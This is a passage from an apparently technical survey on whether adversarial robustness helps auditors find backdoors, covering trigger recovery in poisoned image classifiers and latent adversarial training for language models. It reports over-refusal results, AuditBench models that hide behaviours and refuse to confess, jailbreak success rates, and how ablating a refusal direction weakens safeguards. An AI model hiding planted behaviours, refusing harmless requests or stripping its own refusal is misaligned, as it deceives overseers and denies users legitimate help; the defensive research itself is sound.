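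A more basic problem is that a visualization shows only where a unit's activation peaks. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the activation for another image, or even tell whether that activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger guarantees are possible if the activation can't change quickly. For example, if it ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of ℓ2 distance, every image within a distance of 5 from the peak has an activation of at least 0.5.

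Adversarial training tends to make activations change more slowly as the image changes, so in principle it should help people predict how units respond. But two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart in Euclidean distance, far outside the range of this guarantee. Only experiments can show whether people predict real units well.

### How much better people predict

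Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the strongest such experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested nine image models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, and chose 84 units at random from each. For every unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. The team collected over 130,000 responses and used the 76,000 that passed checks for attention and effort.

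Some participants saw photographs as examples, and others saw synthetic images. The team made synthetic images for seven of the models, leaving out two vision transformers because it found no satisfactory method for them. It adjusted the search for each unit so that settings designed for GoogLeNet wouldn't put other models at a disadvantage.

With synthetic images, people predicted the robust ResNet-50 significantly better than the standard one, and better than every other model except GoogLeNet. With photographs, they scored about 80% on all nine models, and most differences between models were not significant. Photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images for every model tested with both, including the robust one.

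Zimmermann and colleagues call the robust model's gain with synthetic images "substantial and significant". Their other results give a rough range for its size. Guessing gives 50% accuracy and photographs gave about 80%, so the gain must be less than 30 percentage points. The scores of individual units in a pilot study had a standard deviation of 15 points, so with 84 units per model, a difference would have to be about 5 points to be significant. They conclude overall that no models differed to a practically relevant degree, which they set at 10 points. If that conclusion covers synthetic images too, the gain was probably between 5 and 10 points.

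The task was also as easy as the team could make it, since the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least. In a harder version, the team used photographs with slightly less extreme activations. Scores fell sharply even when people saw photographs as examples, and when they saw synthetic images instead, they did little better than chance on the standard ResNet-50. The team didn't run this version on the robust model, so that model's advantage may not extend to the more ordinary images that an auditor would also need to understand.

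Testing people is expensive, so the same group later replaced the participants with a program that compares images by visual similarity, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024). The program's average scores for each model had a correlation of 0.98 with those from human participants. Across 835 models, tested mostly with photographs as examples, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. Robust classifiers are usually less accurate than standard ones, so a fair comparison would have to separate the effect of robustness from that of lower accuracy.

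Better visualization methods may also help without any change to the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which 174 people used visualizations to predict how hiding different parts of a photograph would affect a network's output. Their success depended on both the visualization method and the network. In a study with 58 participants, *VITAL* (2025) found that its new method produced more understandable pictures than existing methods did. An auditor should therefore compare a robust model with a standard model visualized with the best available method.

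Robustness also does not ensure that a model categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people, who chose between two categories for each image. On images designed to make other models disagree, all four predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority choice of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other robust models. People may therefore give a clear visualization a familiar name, such as "dog", even though the model's boundary for that category differs from theirs.

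Robust models produce much clearer visualizations, with pictures going from mostly meaningless to recognizable without any priors, but the evidence for this is mainly researchers' own judgement. The measured gain in people's predictions is probably 5 to 10 points with synthetic images and little or nothing with photographs. An auditor who already has photographs that activate a unit should therefore show people those first. Robustness is more likely to help when no available photograph contains the feature, as with a backdoor trigger that nobody has found.

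## Finding planted triggers with a robustified classifier

An auditor looking for a backdoor usually has no photograph that contains the trigger, so they have to look for clues in the model itself. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, extracted working triggers from poisoned image classifiers by first making the classifiers robust. They presented this as an attack, since it lets someone take control of a poisoned classifier without knowing the secret trigger. But the same steps work as an audit, and they also tested whether people could use them to tell poisoned classifiers from clean ones. Their study is therefore the most direct test on image models of whether adversarial training makes auditing easier.

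### Looking for the trigger through a denoiser

Suppose a poisoned classifier labels pandas correctly but outputs "airplane" whenever a small sticker appears in the picture. A panda photograph with the sticker is then an adversarial example with a large perturbation. A colour sticker of 30 by 30 pixels covers 2,700 values, and changing each by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 21. An attack allowed a perturbation of that size could therefore produce something like the sticker. On a standard classifier, the result is mostly noise with a vague trace of the trigger, but the trace should be much clearer on a robust classifier because its gradients follow visible features.

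Sun and colleagues made their classifiers robust with denoised smoothing, which turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(D(x + δ)) = c ), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

D is the denoiser, and δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every value in the image. In practice, the denoiser cleans many noisy copies of the image, f classifies each one, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A faint perturbation rarely changes this prediction because the noise masks it.

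The denoiser and the noise act only on the input, so the weights of f stay exactly as they were. The audit has four steps:

1. Put a denoiser in front of the suspect classifier. The team used a public one trained on ImageNet and set σ to 1, as large as the whole range from black to white.
2. Run PGD on the smoothed classifier for 100 steps, starting from ordinary test photographs, with an ℓ2 budget of 20 or 60. Each step estimates the gradient from 16 noisy copies. The attack only pushes the image away from its correct class, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which class the backdoor targets.
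3. Look through the results for dense patches of colour that don't belong in the scene. Crop one out, or make a plain patch of the same colour.
4. Take the denoiser away, paste the patch into other photographs, and count how often the original classifier switches to the same wrong class.

The last step keeps the denoiser from misleading the auditor. If the denoiser creates a strange pattern of its own, that pattern will probably not affect the original classifier.

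### Poisoned, clean and camouflaged cases

The team first tried this on six small classifiers that sorted ImageNet photographs into two or five classes, poisoned in three different ways. In every case, the team's best patch worked better than the planted trigger. In one five-class model, for example, the planted trigger succeeded on 72.6% of images and the best patch on 89.2%. An automated method that models the range of possible triggers reached 43.6%. Random crops from the same adversarial images reached only 11.0%, so the person's choice of patch mattered a lot. Two of the six classifiers are weaker evidence about standard models, because the team managed to plant the backdoor in them only by starting from adversarially trained networks.

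Any classifier can be vulnerable to a well-designed patch, so the method also needs to give a different result when there is no backdoor. On clean ImageNet classifiers, the team saw no obvious pattern with a budget of 20. With a budget of 60 they found something to crop, but the resulting patches caused few errors. The difference was less clear for two clean classifiers from TrojAI, a US government programme that publishes collections of clean and poisoned models for testing detectors. They classified more than half of the patched images correctly, but may still have made many errors, so an auditor should also check whether a classifier assigns all the misclassified images to the same class.

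A trigger can also blend in with the images' own colours. The team poisoned a classifier of pandas and airplanes with a trigger that was black and white, like a panda. No suspicious patch of colour appeared, although black areas tended to have straight vertical or horizontal edges, like those in the trigger. After raising the budget to 100, the team cropped two noisy patches that succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted trigger, but neither looked like it. The procedure can therefore show that a backdoor exists and which class it targets without revealing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

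The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch. Attackers have used photo filters, slight warping, watermarks, blended images and reflections as triggers, and cropping a region won't capture most of these. Sun and colleagues left the filter triggers out of their TrojAI tests. On patch triggers, their average success fell from 98.8% in TrojAI's first collection to 82.2% in its fourth, as the backdoors became more complex.

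### The user study

The team worried that their own expertise might explain these results, so they recruited 15 people with a computer science background who knew basic machine learning but not backdoors. Each person saw ten classifiers with the correct answers, then judged whether each of 50 others was poisoned. One group of five used the full procedure through an interactive tool. Another used the same tool with adversarial examples of the original, unsmoothed classifier. The third saw only saliency maps for clean images.

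| What participants used | Correct judgements | Success of their patches on poisoned classifiers | Success of their patches on clean classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustified classifier | 89% | 97% | 6% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 68% | 80% | 5% |
| Saliency maps | 52% | – | – |

If about half of the classifiers were poisoned, the people with saliency maps did little better than guessing. Their result is limited evidence about robustness, since they could not build a patch and test it. The two groups with the interactive tool give a fair comparison because they differed only in whether the classifier was robustified. The gain from robustifying it was 21 percentage points, much larger than any gain robustness has been shown to give when people predict single units from visualizations.

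This is good evidence that robustifying a classifier can help an audit, but the study was small. With five people in a group, one or two unusually careful participants could noticeably shift the average. The classifiers came from the easiest TrojAI collection, and participants knew they were looking for a backdoor. The study also didn't involve adversarial training, since the robustness came entirely from the denoiser.

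### Backdoors in adversarially trained classifiers

If the developer has already trained the deployed classifier adversarially, auditors can search it for triggers directly. *Towards Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Robust Machine Learning Models* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) presents a detector for this case called AEGIS. It starts from 500 random training images and alters each one until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class, such as "sneaker". In a clean model, the altered images all acquire features of sneakers. In a poisoned model whose target is "sneaker", some acquire the trigger instead, such as a small square in the corner.

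A program then collects the last hidden layer's activations for the altered images and for real training images, reduces them to a few dimensions, and counts the clusters. A clean class normally gives two clusters, one of real images and one of altered images. A third cluster suggests that the model has learned two different things under one label, and a person can look at the images in that cluster to see what the other thing is.

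AEGIS identified 11 of 12 poisoned models and flagged no clean ones. When naming the target class, it wrongly flagged other classes 11.1% of the time. All the models classified small images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. The detector needs clean training data, and it works only on robust models, because images altered using a standard model don't show recognizable features.

Soremekun and colleagues also found that adversarial training gave little protection against backdoors. Their triggers succeeded 67.8% of the time on robust models and 75.9% on standard ones. Weng, Lee and Wu had a more worrying result in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. They trained a standard network and a robust one on the same data. The table gives percentages.

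| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, robust | Backdoor success, standard | Backdoor success, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 98.8 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 79.3 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 55.5 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Weng and colleagues think that adversarial training makes a network rely more on large, visible features. A sticker that always appears with the same label is such a feature, and adversarial training doesn't teach the network to ignore it, because the sticker changes the image far more than the perturbations allowed in training. However, robust networks also learned a subtler trigger more readily, which only removed the blue from a small region. Its success rate on ImageNet rose from 1.1% to 16.4%, and the preference for visible features doesn't explain this well.

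The reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, preferred a narrower reading. They wrote that robust and standard networks use different features, and that robust ones are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the label. That fits the contrary result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), where a backdoor succeeded every time after standard training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the standard network got 1% of its training examples wrong and the robust network got 7% wrong, probably because the robust network had failed to learn the mislabelled images.

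Label correctness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Soremekun and colleagues used wrong labels and their backdoors survived adversarial training. A later study, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training and on the trigger's pattern. Developers who plan to deploy a robust model should therefore check their training data for triggers rather than rely on adversarial training to remove them.

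Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, filter suspicious training data and then train adversarially on the rest, which produces a robust model without the backdoor. This model suits users, but not an auditor who needs a robust copy that still contains the backdoor.

### Do automatic trigger searches work better on robust models?

The evidence conflicts here too. Neural Cleanse is a widely used program that takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign almost any image to that class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Soremekun and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse failed to detect backdoors in robust models, and argued that adversarial training removes the sensitivity to small patterns that the program relies on.

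Weng and colleagues, however, found that trigger recovery worked better on robust models. They used the recovered patterns to train the backdoor out of each network. For a complex watermark trigger on ImageNet, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 96.3% to 39.8% in the standard network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the robust one. The pattern recovered from the robust network also looked more like the real trigger.

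But the standard network learned its backdoor from mislabelled images, while the robust network learned a different one from correctly labelled images. Removing a backdoor is also weak evidence that a program has found the trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that if the target class is known, this kind of retraining can push a backdoor's success rate below 30% even with random images in place of the recovered trigger. Audits need detection, which is also the harder test, so the negative result deserves more weight.

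Correctly labelled triggers may also be a problem for AEGIS, which relies on poisoned images forming their own cluster. Weng and colleagues tested an older method that clusters activations to separate poisoned training images from clean ones. With 1% of the ImageNet data poisoned, all the images it removed from the standard network's training set were poisoned, compared with 9.7% for the robust network. The labels again differed between the two cases, but in the robust network the activations of poisoned images were very similar to those of ordinary ones.

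### Better tools for ordinary classifiers

Another option is to improve the search and leave the classifier alone. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this by changing what the attack can alter. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts the internal activations of an image generator G, which turns them into a patch:

min over δ of E[ L(f(x with patch G(δ)), t) ] + R(G(δ))

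Here δ is the change to the generator's activations and t is the wrong class the attack aims for. E averages over different photographs, positions and distortions such as blurring, so the patch has to work in many settings. R penalizes noisy textures and, optionally, patches that look like class t. The generator tends to produce objects and textures, so a person can often describe the resulting patch.

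The team checked their descriptions by pasting real objects into photographs. Patches that made a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light. After the team pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The published examples are the six photographs out of 50 on which each object worked best, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

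The ResNet-50 under study was trained normally, but the tool used two adversarially trained networks to judge what a patch resembled, because this made the results easier to interpret. An auditor may therefore get some benefit from robust networks without making the audited model robust. The team reported that the results were easier to interpret but didn't measure the improvement.

They then helped build the benchmark of 12 backdoors in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify any image as "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture. The other four were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the network classify the image as "cicada". The researchers planted all 12 in one ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it for two passes through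 the data, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. The patch and style triggers succeeded at least 82% of the time, and the everyday objects between 31% and 43%.

The study compared nine synthesis methods, two of them new. For each method, 100 people looked at ten synthetic images per backdoor and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. Showing them the images from all nine methods did slightly better, though not significantly, and no method reliably revealed the style triggers. Images for the backdoor's target output were more useful than images for inner neurons associated with it, since many of those neurons respond to things unrelated to the trigger.

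The 49% doesn't show that these tools are worse than the denoiser procedure, which scored 89%, because the two tests were different. Sun and colleagues asked people whether a classifier was poisoned, let them test their guesses, and used only patch triggers. The benchmark task was to pick the trigger from eight possible answers, which made it easier in one respect than a real audit, where the auditor has no such list.

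*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to improve on this score using the same network. A team led by Jieun Yun set the new record with an improved patch generator. Contestants also tried to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team found all four, as did Angus Nicolson, whose method ranks written concepts instead of producing images. Both methods compared the poisoned network with a clean one trained on the same classes, but an auditor of a private model may not have a clean network to compare. Style triggers remained very hard to find.

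Neither the benchmark nor the competition included an adversarially trained network, so their results provide only a baseline for testing the proposal. Anyone who repeats the survey on a robust ResNet-50 would need to make each trigger work as often in that network as in the original. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that a robust network might learn some triggers more strongly, which could make them easier to find even if the network were no easier to interpret.

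### Trigger recovery since 2025

Recent work has mostly continued to improve the search rather than the model. *Isolate Trigger* addresses attacks that hide a trigger among the ordinary features of an image, where an imprecise search tends to recover those features instead. *InverTune* (2025) recovers triggers from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It can recover triggers spread across the whole image, which the denoiser procedure can't handle. *CSO-LLM* (2026) searches for trigger words in language models. Older methods sometimes found a one-token trigger but did much worse than CSO-LLM on the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously".

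The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that such searches performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. But they needed a lot of computation and careful tuning, and had trouble when several triggers led to the same class or a trigger resembled normal data. A robust model might help with the tuning, since its gradients are less noisy, but it wouldn't make a trigger that looks like normal data stand out.

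Attackers have also adapted. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) distinguishes recovering the planted trigger from recovering any trigger that works, and describes an attack called BELT that makes near-copies of the planted trigger less likely to work. Sun and colleagues' procedure succeeds because a poisoned classifier usually responds to many patches besides the planted one. If the classifier responded to very few others, the backdoor would be harder to find this way, even if the robustified classifier produced perfectly clear pictures.

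## Making a language model robust in embedding or latent space

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in an image because text can't change gradually. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no word lies 1% of the way from "dog" to "cat". Adversarial training for image classifiers depends on such small steps, so researchers who work on language models apply it inside the network, where words are represented as numbers. This makes the models harder to misuse, but an auditor may gain little if the training also removes the flaw the auditor is looking for.

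### Why text needs a different attack

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then updates these numbers, and the model uses the final ones to predict the next token.

PGD can follow a gradient through the embeddings, but an attack on the text has to choose whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes to add to a prompt. A common attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to find the best one.

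Adversarial training has to repeat the attack throughout training, so using GCG takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, took 2,570 forward or backward passes through the model for each update to an adversarial example. Ten steps of gradient attack on the embeddings took 20 passes.

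### Continuous adversarial training

The method that Xhonneux and colleagues proposed, continuous adversarial training (CAT), attacks the embeddings. If a prompt x has tokens v₁ to vₙ with embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), the attacker adds a separate perturbation to each:

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The altered embeddings generally don't match any real tokens, so nobody could carry out this attack by typing text. Swapping one token for another also usually moves an embedding much further than ε. Resistance to these perturbations might therefore not carry over to real text, so the team had to test whether it did.

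The usual image attack raises the loss on the correct answer. CAT's attack instead lowers the loss on a particular harmful answer ŷ. Training then makes a safe answer y more likely and the harmful one less likely, despite the perturbation:

min over θ of E[ −0.5 · log p(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E[ −log p(y′ | x′) ]

The last term is ordinary training on harmless prompts x′ with good answers y′. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request. The team used seven harmless examples for each harmful one, and sharply reduced the influence of the first two terms once those terms were low enough. A variant called CAPO needs no harmless examples because its loss discourages the model from moving far from the original.

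The robustness carried over to text, but unevenly. On 40 harmful requests, CAT reduced GCG's success rate against Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, only from 90% to 77.5%. Fine-tuning another model without the attack barely reduced GCG's success, so most of the gain came from the perturbations. The team also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although the reported p-value implies that they compared only four models.

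### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. Let f be the part of the network before the perturbed layer and g the rest, so that the ordinary output is g(f(x)). The training problem is then

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Training alternates between attacks and weight updates, as it does for images, but PGD perturbs the activations f(x) instead of the prompt. An embedding attack is the special case in which f is just the embedding lookup.

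In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used LAT against flaws that developers haven't identified. They expected latent attacks to set off such flaws without the usual trigger because hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does. Suppose a secret phrase moves the activations 4 units in some direction, and the bad behaviour begins after 3 units. An attacker who can move the activations up to 3.5 units could set off the behaviour from an ordinary prompt without discovering the phrase, but an attacker limited to 2 units could not.

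The idea is similar to Christiano's pseudo-inputs, since the attacker specifies an internal state without finding text that produces it. It also has a similar weakness. With a budget of 20, the attacker might create states that no text could produce, and the model would have to learn correct answers for situations that never arise. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping each perturbed activation within the range found in the current batch.

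### Steering the attack towards a named behaviour

That version of LAT is untargeted, because the attack tries to make the model wrong in any way it can. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version for developers who know what kind of behaviour they want to prevent. The attacker solves

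min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where ỹ is an example of the unwanted behaviour, such as an answer that complies with a dangerous request. The model then learns to refuse despite the perturbation. The attack changes only the activations for the prompt, because the attacker and the model train on different answers.

The team combined targeted LAT with refusal training and embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after refusal training alone. The success rate of another attack, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's answer, fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% after refusal training alone. In a separate comparison, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

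### Layers, radius and attack steps

Casper and colleagues perturbed a single early layer, the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own perturbation budget. Both arrangements are still in use, as the settings below show. The first row comes from *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), and the others from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

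| Model | Layers perturbed | ℓ2 radius (ε) | Attack steps | How training preserves ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chat model | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 6 | 16 | Stops before test scores fall |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier | 4 | 1.0 | 8 | Adds the loss on unperturbed text |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, classifier | 8 | 1.5 | 8 | Adds the loss on unperturbed text |
| Pythia-1.4B, classifier | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | Adds the loss on unperturbed text |

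When Merzouk and colleagues attacked one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 worked best, while the embeddings and the final layers were much less effective. A larger radius always made their model more robust, but increases beyond 1 added little.

The radii in the table aren't directly comparable, because the typical size of activations differs between models and layers. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the radius or choose it in a principled way, and most teams try several values. For embeddings, Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius ε as a share of the average embedding length, mostly between 5% and 10%, though they used 30% for two of the CAT models.

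Sheshadri and colleagues preserved ordinary behaviour in two ways. For Llama 2, they alternated LAT with normal training on harmless conversations. For Llama 3, they penalized the model when its predictions on harmless text differed from the original model's, and this method generally worked better. The penalty should suit an auditor who wants a robust copy that resembles the original, but it constrains only the copy's outputs, so the internal computations may still change.

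### Effects on ability and willingness to answer

LAT and CAT slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3 8B fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after LAT, and Mistral-7B fell from 54.3% to 50.7% after CAT. The LAT-trained Llama model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in a similar style to the harmful ones.

Exams like MMLU can miss a large increase in refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that researchers usually give MMLU questions without the formatting that surrounds a real chat message. A model trained with R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU this way, but in the chat format it answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began "Could you please". CAT also made one small model, Phi-3-Mini, answer fewer of the harmless requests, 65% instead of 97.5%.

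Merzouk and colleagues found a more extreme case using 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, and the version trained with targeted LAT refused 99%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues reported, because the prompts were harder and the model was different. Together, the results suggest that a model trained with LAT can still answer plain requests while refusing almost anything that looks sensitive. Auditing such a copy by conversation would work poorly, since it would refuse prompts that might reveal a flaw in the original.

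The same team then showed that the training data matters a great deal. They applied targeted LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", training the model to disagree with each one while the attack pushed it towards agreement. The resulting model resisted harmful requests about as well as, or better than, the ordinary LAT version, although this training included none. But it also refused 66% of the harmless prompts. The researchers don't yet know why this works.

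Developers can also block harmful answers without changing the weights. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* by adjusting selected SAE features while the model runs. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the SAE method preserved much more of the model's usefulness. Developers can also change the strength of the SAE method after training, whereas LAT produces a model with a fixed balance between safety and usefulness. An auditor can switch the SAE adjustment off and study the original model, but the method offers none of the benefits that robust weights might bring.

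### How much computation LAT saves

Xhonneux and colleagues report that a complete training run with CAPO, their method, takes 299 times less computation than one with R2D2. Part of the difference comes from training on fewer adversarial examples, since updating each one takes only 128.5 times less computation. Sheshadri and colleagues used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many can run in parallel. Their method still took nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training.

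According to He and colleagues, the attack's eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation in LAT. They reduced this by running the attack on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing 25% of the neurons in one part of each layer. They kept the neurons whose activations and gradients suggested the most influence on the loss, a method borrowed from interpretability research. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with this copy, compared with 95% after training with a copy made by removing neurons at random.

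To reduce computation further, the team froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to the activations. Together, the two changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average. The saving was 41% for the 3-billion-parameter model but only 16% for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2% to 15%. All these models were classifiers, so the effect on a chat model's refusals is unknown. Freezing the weights may not help an auditor, because most of the network keeps the features it had before.

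Latent attacks take less compute than attacks on text, but they can't always replace them. He and colleagues also trained Pythia-1.4B on a password-checking task with very short prompts, where the attacker's suffix was nearly as long as the prompt. GCG succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 88% after LAT and 4% after R2D2. Anyone making a language model robust should therefore test it against attacks on real text as well as the perturbations used in training.

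### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained further with embedding attacks, and one trained further with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. For each version, they recorded activations for 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and calculated the difference between the activations in each pair.

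They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the differences into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. If the first few components explain most of the variation, an analyst can use those few directions to summarize how the model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

The team also estimated a single "refusal direction" for each version of the model from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. They removed that direction from the version's activations and counted how often the model still refused harmful requests.

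| Training | Variation explained by first component | Variation explained by second component | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated the differences in two components, which together explained about 74% of the variation, while embedding attacks spread them out slightly. The team had expected LAT to spread out the representation of refusal. A more compact representation should help an analyst, who could monitor two directions instead of many.

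Latent adversarial training (LAT) may also make refusal easier to disable for anyone who can edit the model's activations. The evidence is clear only when LAT is compared with training against embedding attacks. Abbas and colleagues describe LAT as notably worse than the ordinary model, but the gap is 3.5 percentage points on 520 requests, which could easily be chance.

Removing the LAT model's refusal direction from the ordinary model reduced refusals to 10.8%, about half the rate left by removing the ordinary model's own direction. Removing it from the model trained with embedding attacks reduced refusals to 13.7%. The LAT model's direction therefore seems to describe refusal better, even in models trained without LAT. This supports studying a robust copy to learn about the original, but it also means that a robust copy could help someone weaken the original's safeguards.

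These results come from one model and one way of applying LAT. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so some of the variation may reflect their topics and wording rather than refusal. In some layers, the two kinds of request appeared harder to separate after LAT, which is some evidence against the representation being clearer. A direct test would be whether analysts who know the leading components can predict which new requests each model will refuse.

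### Removing a planted behaviour or revealing it

Auditors look for unknown behaviours as well as known ones such as refusal, and LAT may remove the unknown ones before anyone finds them. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They trained these models without the keywords, using a separate collection of harmful text to direct the attack towards harmful behaviour.

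A scoring model rated the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one keyword, the average score was −7.0 before training, −1.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and 2.8 when the team added LAT. LAT also greatly improved the scores for the other keywords. MMLU scores with LAT were less than one percentage point lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

The results are less dependable without a target. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned it on harmless text. LAT removed these same backdoors better than embedding attacks did with one dataset, but worse with another. LAT, embedding attacks and even random perturbations made a backdoor stronger with some settings.

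If LAT succeeds, users have a safer model, but the auditor doesn't learn what the trigger was, what it did or how it got into the model, so the developer may train the next model on the same poisoned data. Sun and colleagues' procedure for images produces a patch that the auditor can test on the original classifier. LAT produces only perturbations of activations, and the auditor can't tell from these which words would cause them.

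Other removal methods have the same limitation. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that after removal, backdoors still worked 2.9% to 5.9% of the time on average, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether training a model to ignore triggers that researchers planted can also remove unknown ones. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) requires the defender to know the trigger, so it is useful once an audit has found it.

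A behaviour may also survive in a form that is harder to trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to lose certain knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. On average, this closed 74.7% of the performance gap with the original model for ordinary methods and 59.9% for methods with LAT, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but didn't prevent its recovery. They concluded that their results support but don't confirm the idea that LAT removes the mechanisms behind a behaviour. Behavioural adversarial training can be worse for an auditor, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the *AuditBench* models that had learned not to confess still showed their hidden behaviours.

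The safest approach is to audit the original model before applying LAT and keep its weights, even if the developer plans to deploy the LAT-trained version. The auditor can also run the latent attack without training the model and read its outputs, since Casper and colleagues suggest using such attacks to evaluate hidden abilities. But a large enough perturbation will make almost any model misbehave, so a harmful answer isn't evidence of a backdoor. A more informative test would compare the smallest perturbation that causes the behaviour in the suspect model with the smallest that causes it in a similar model known to be clean.

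## Whether a robust language model has simpler circuits

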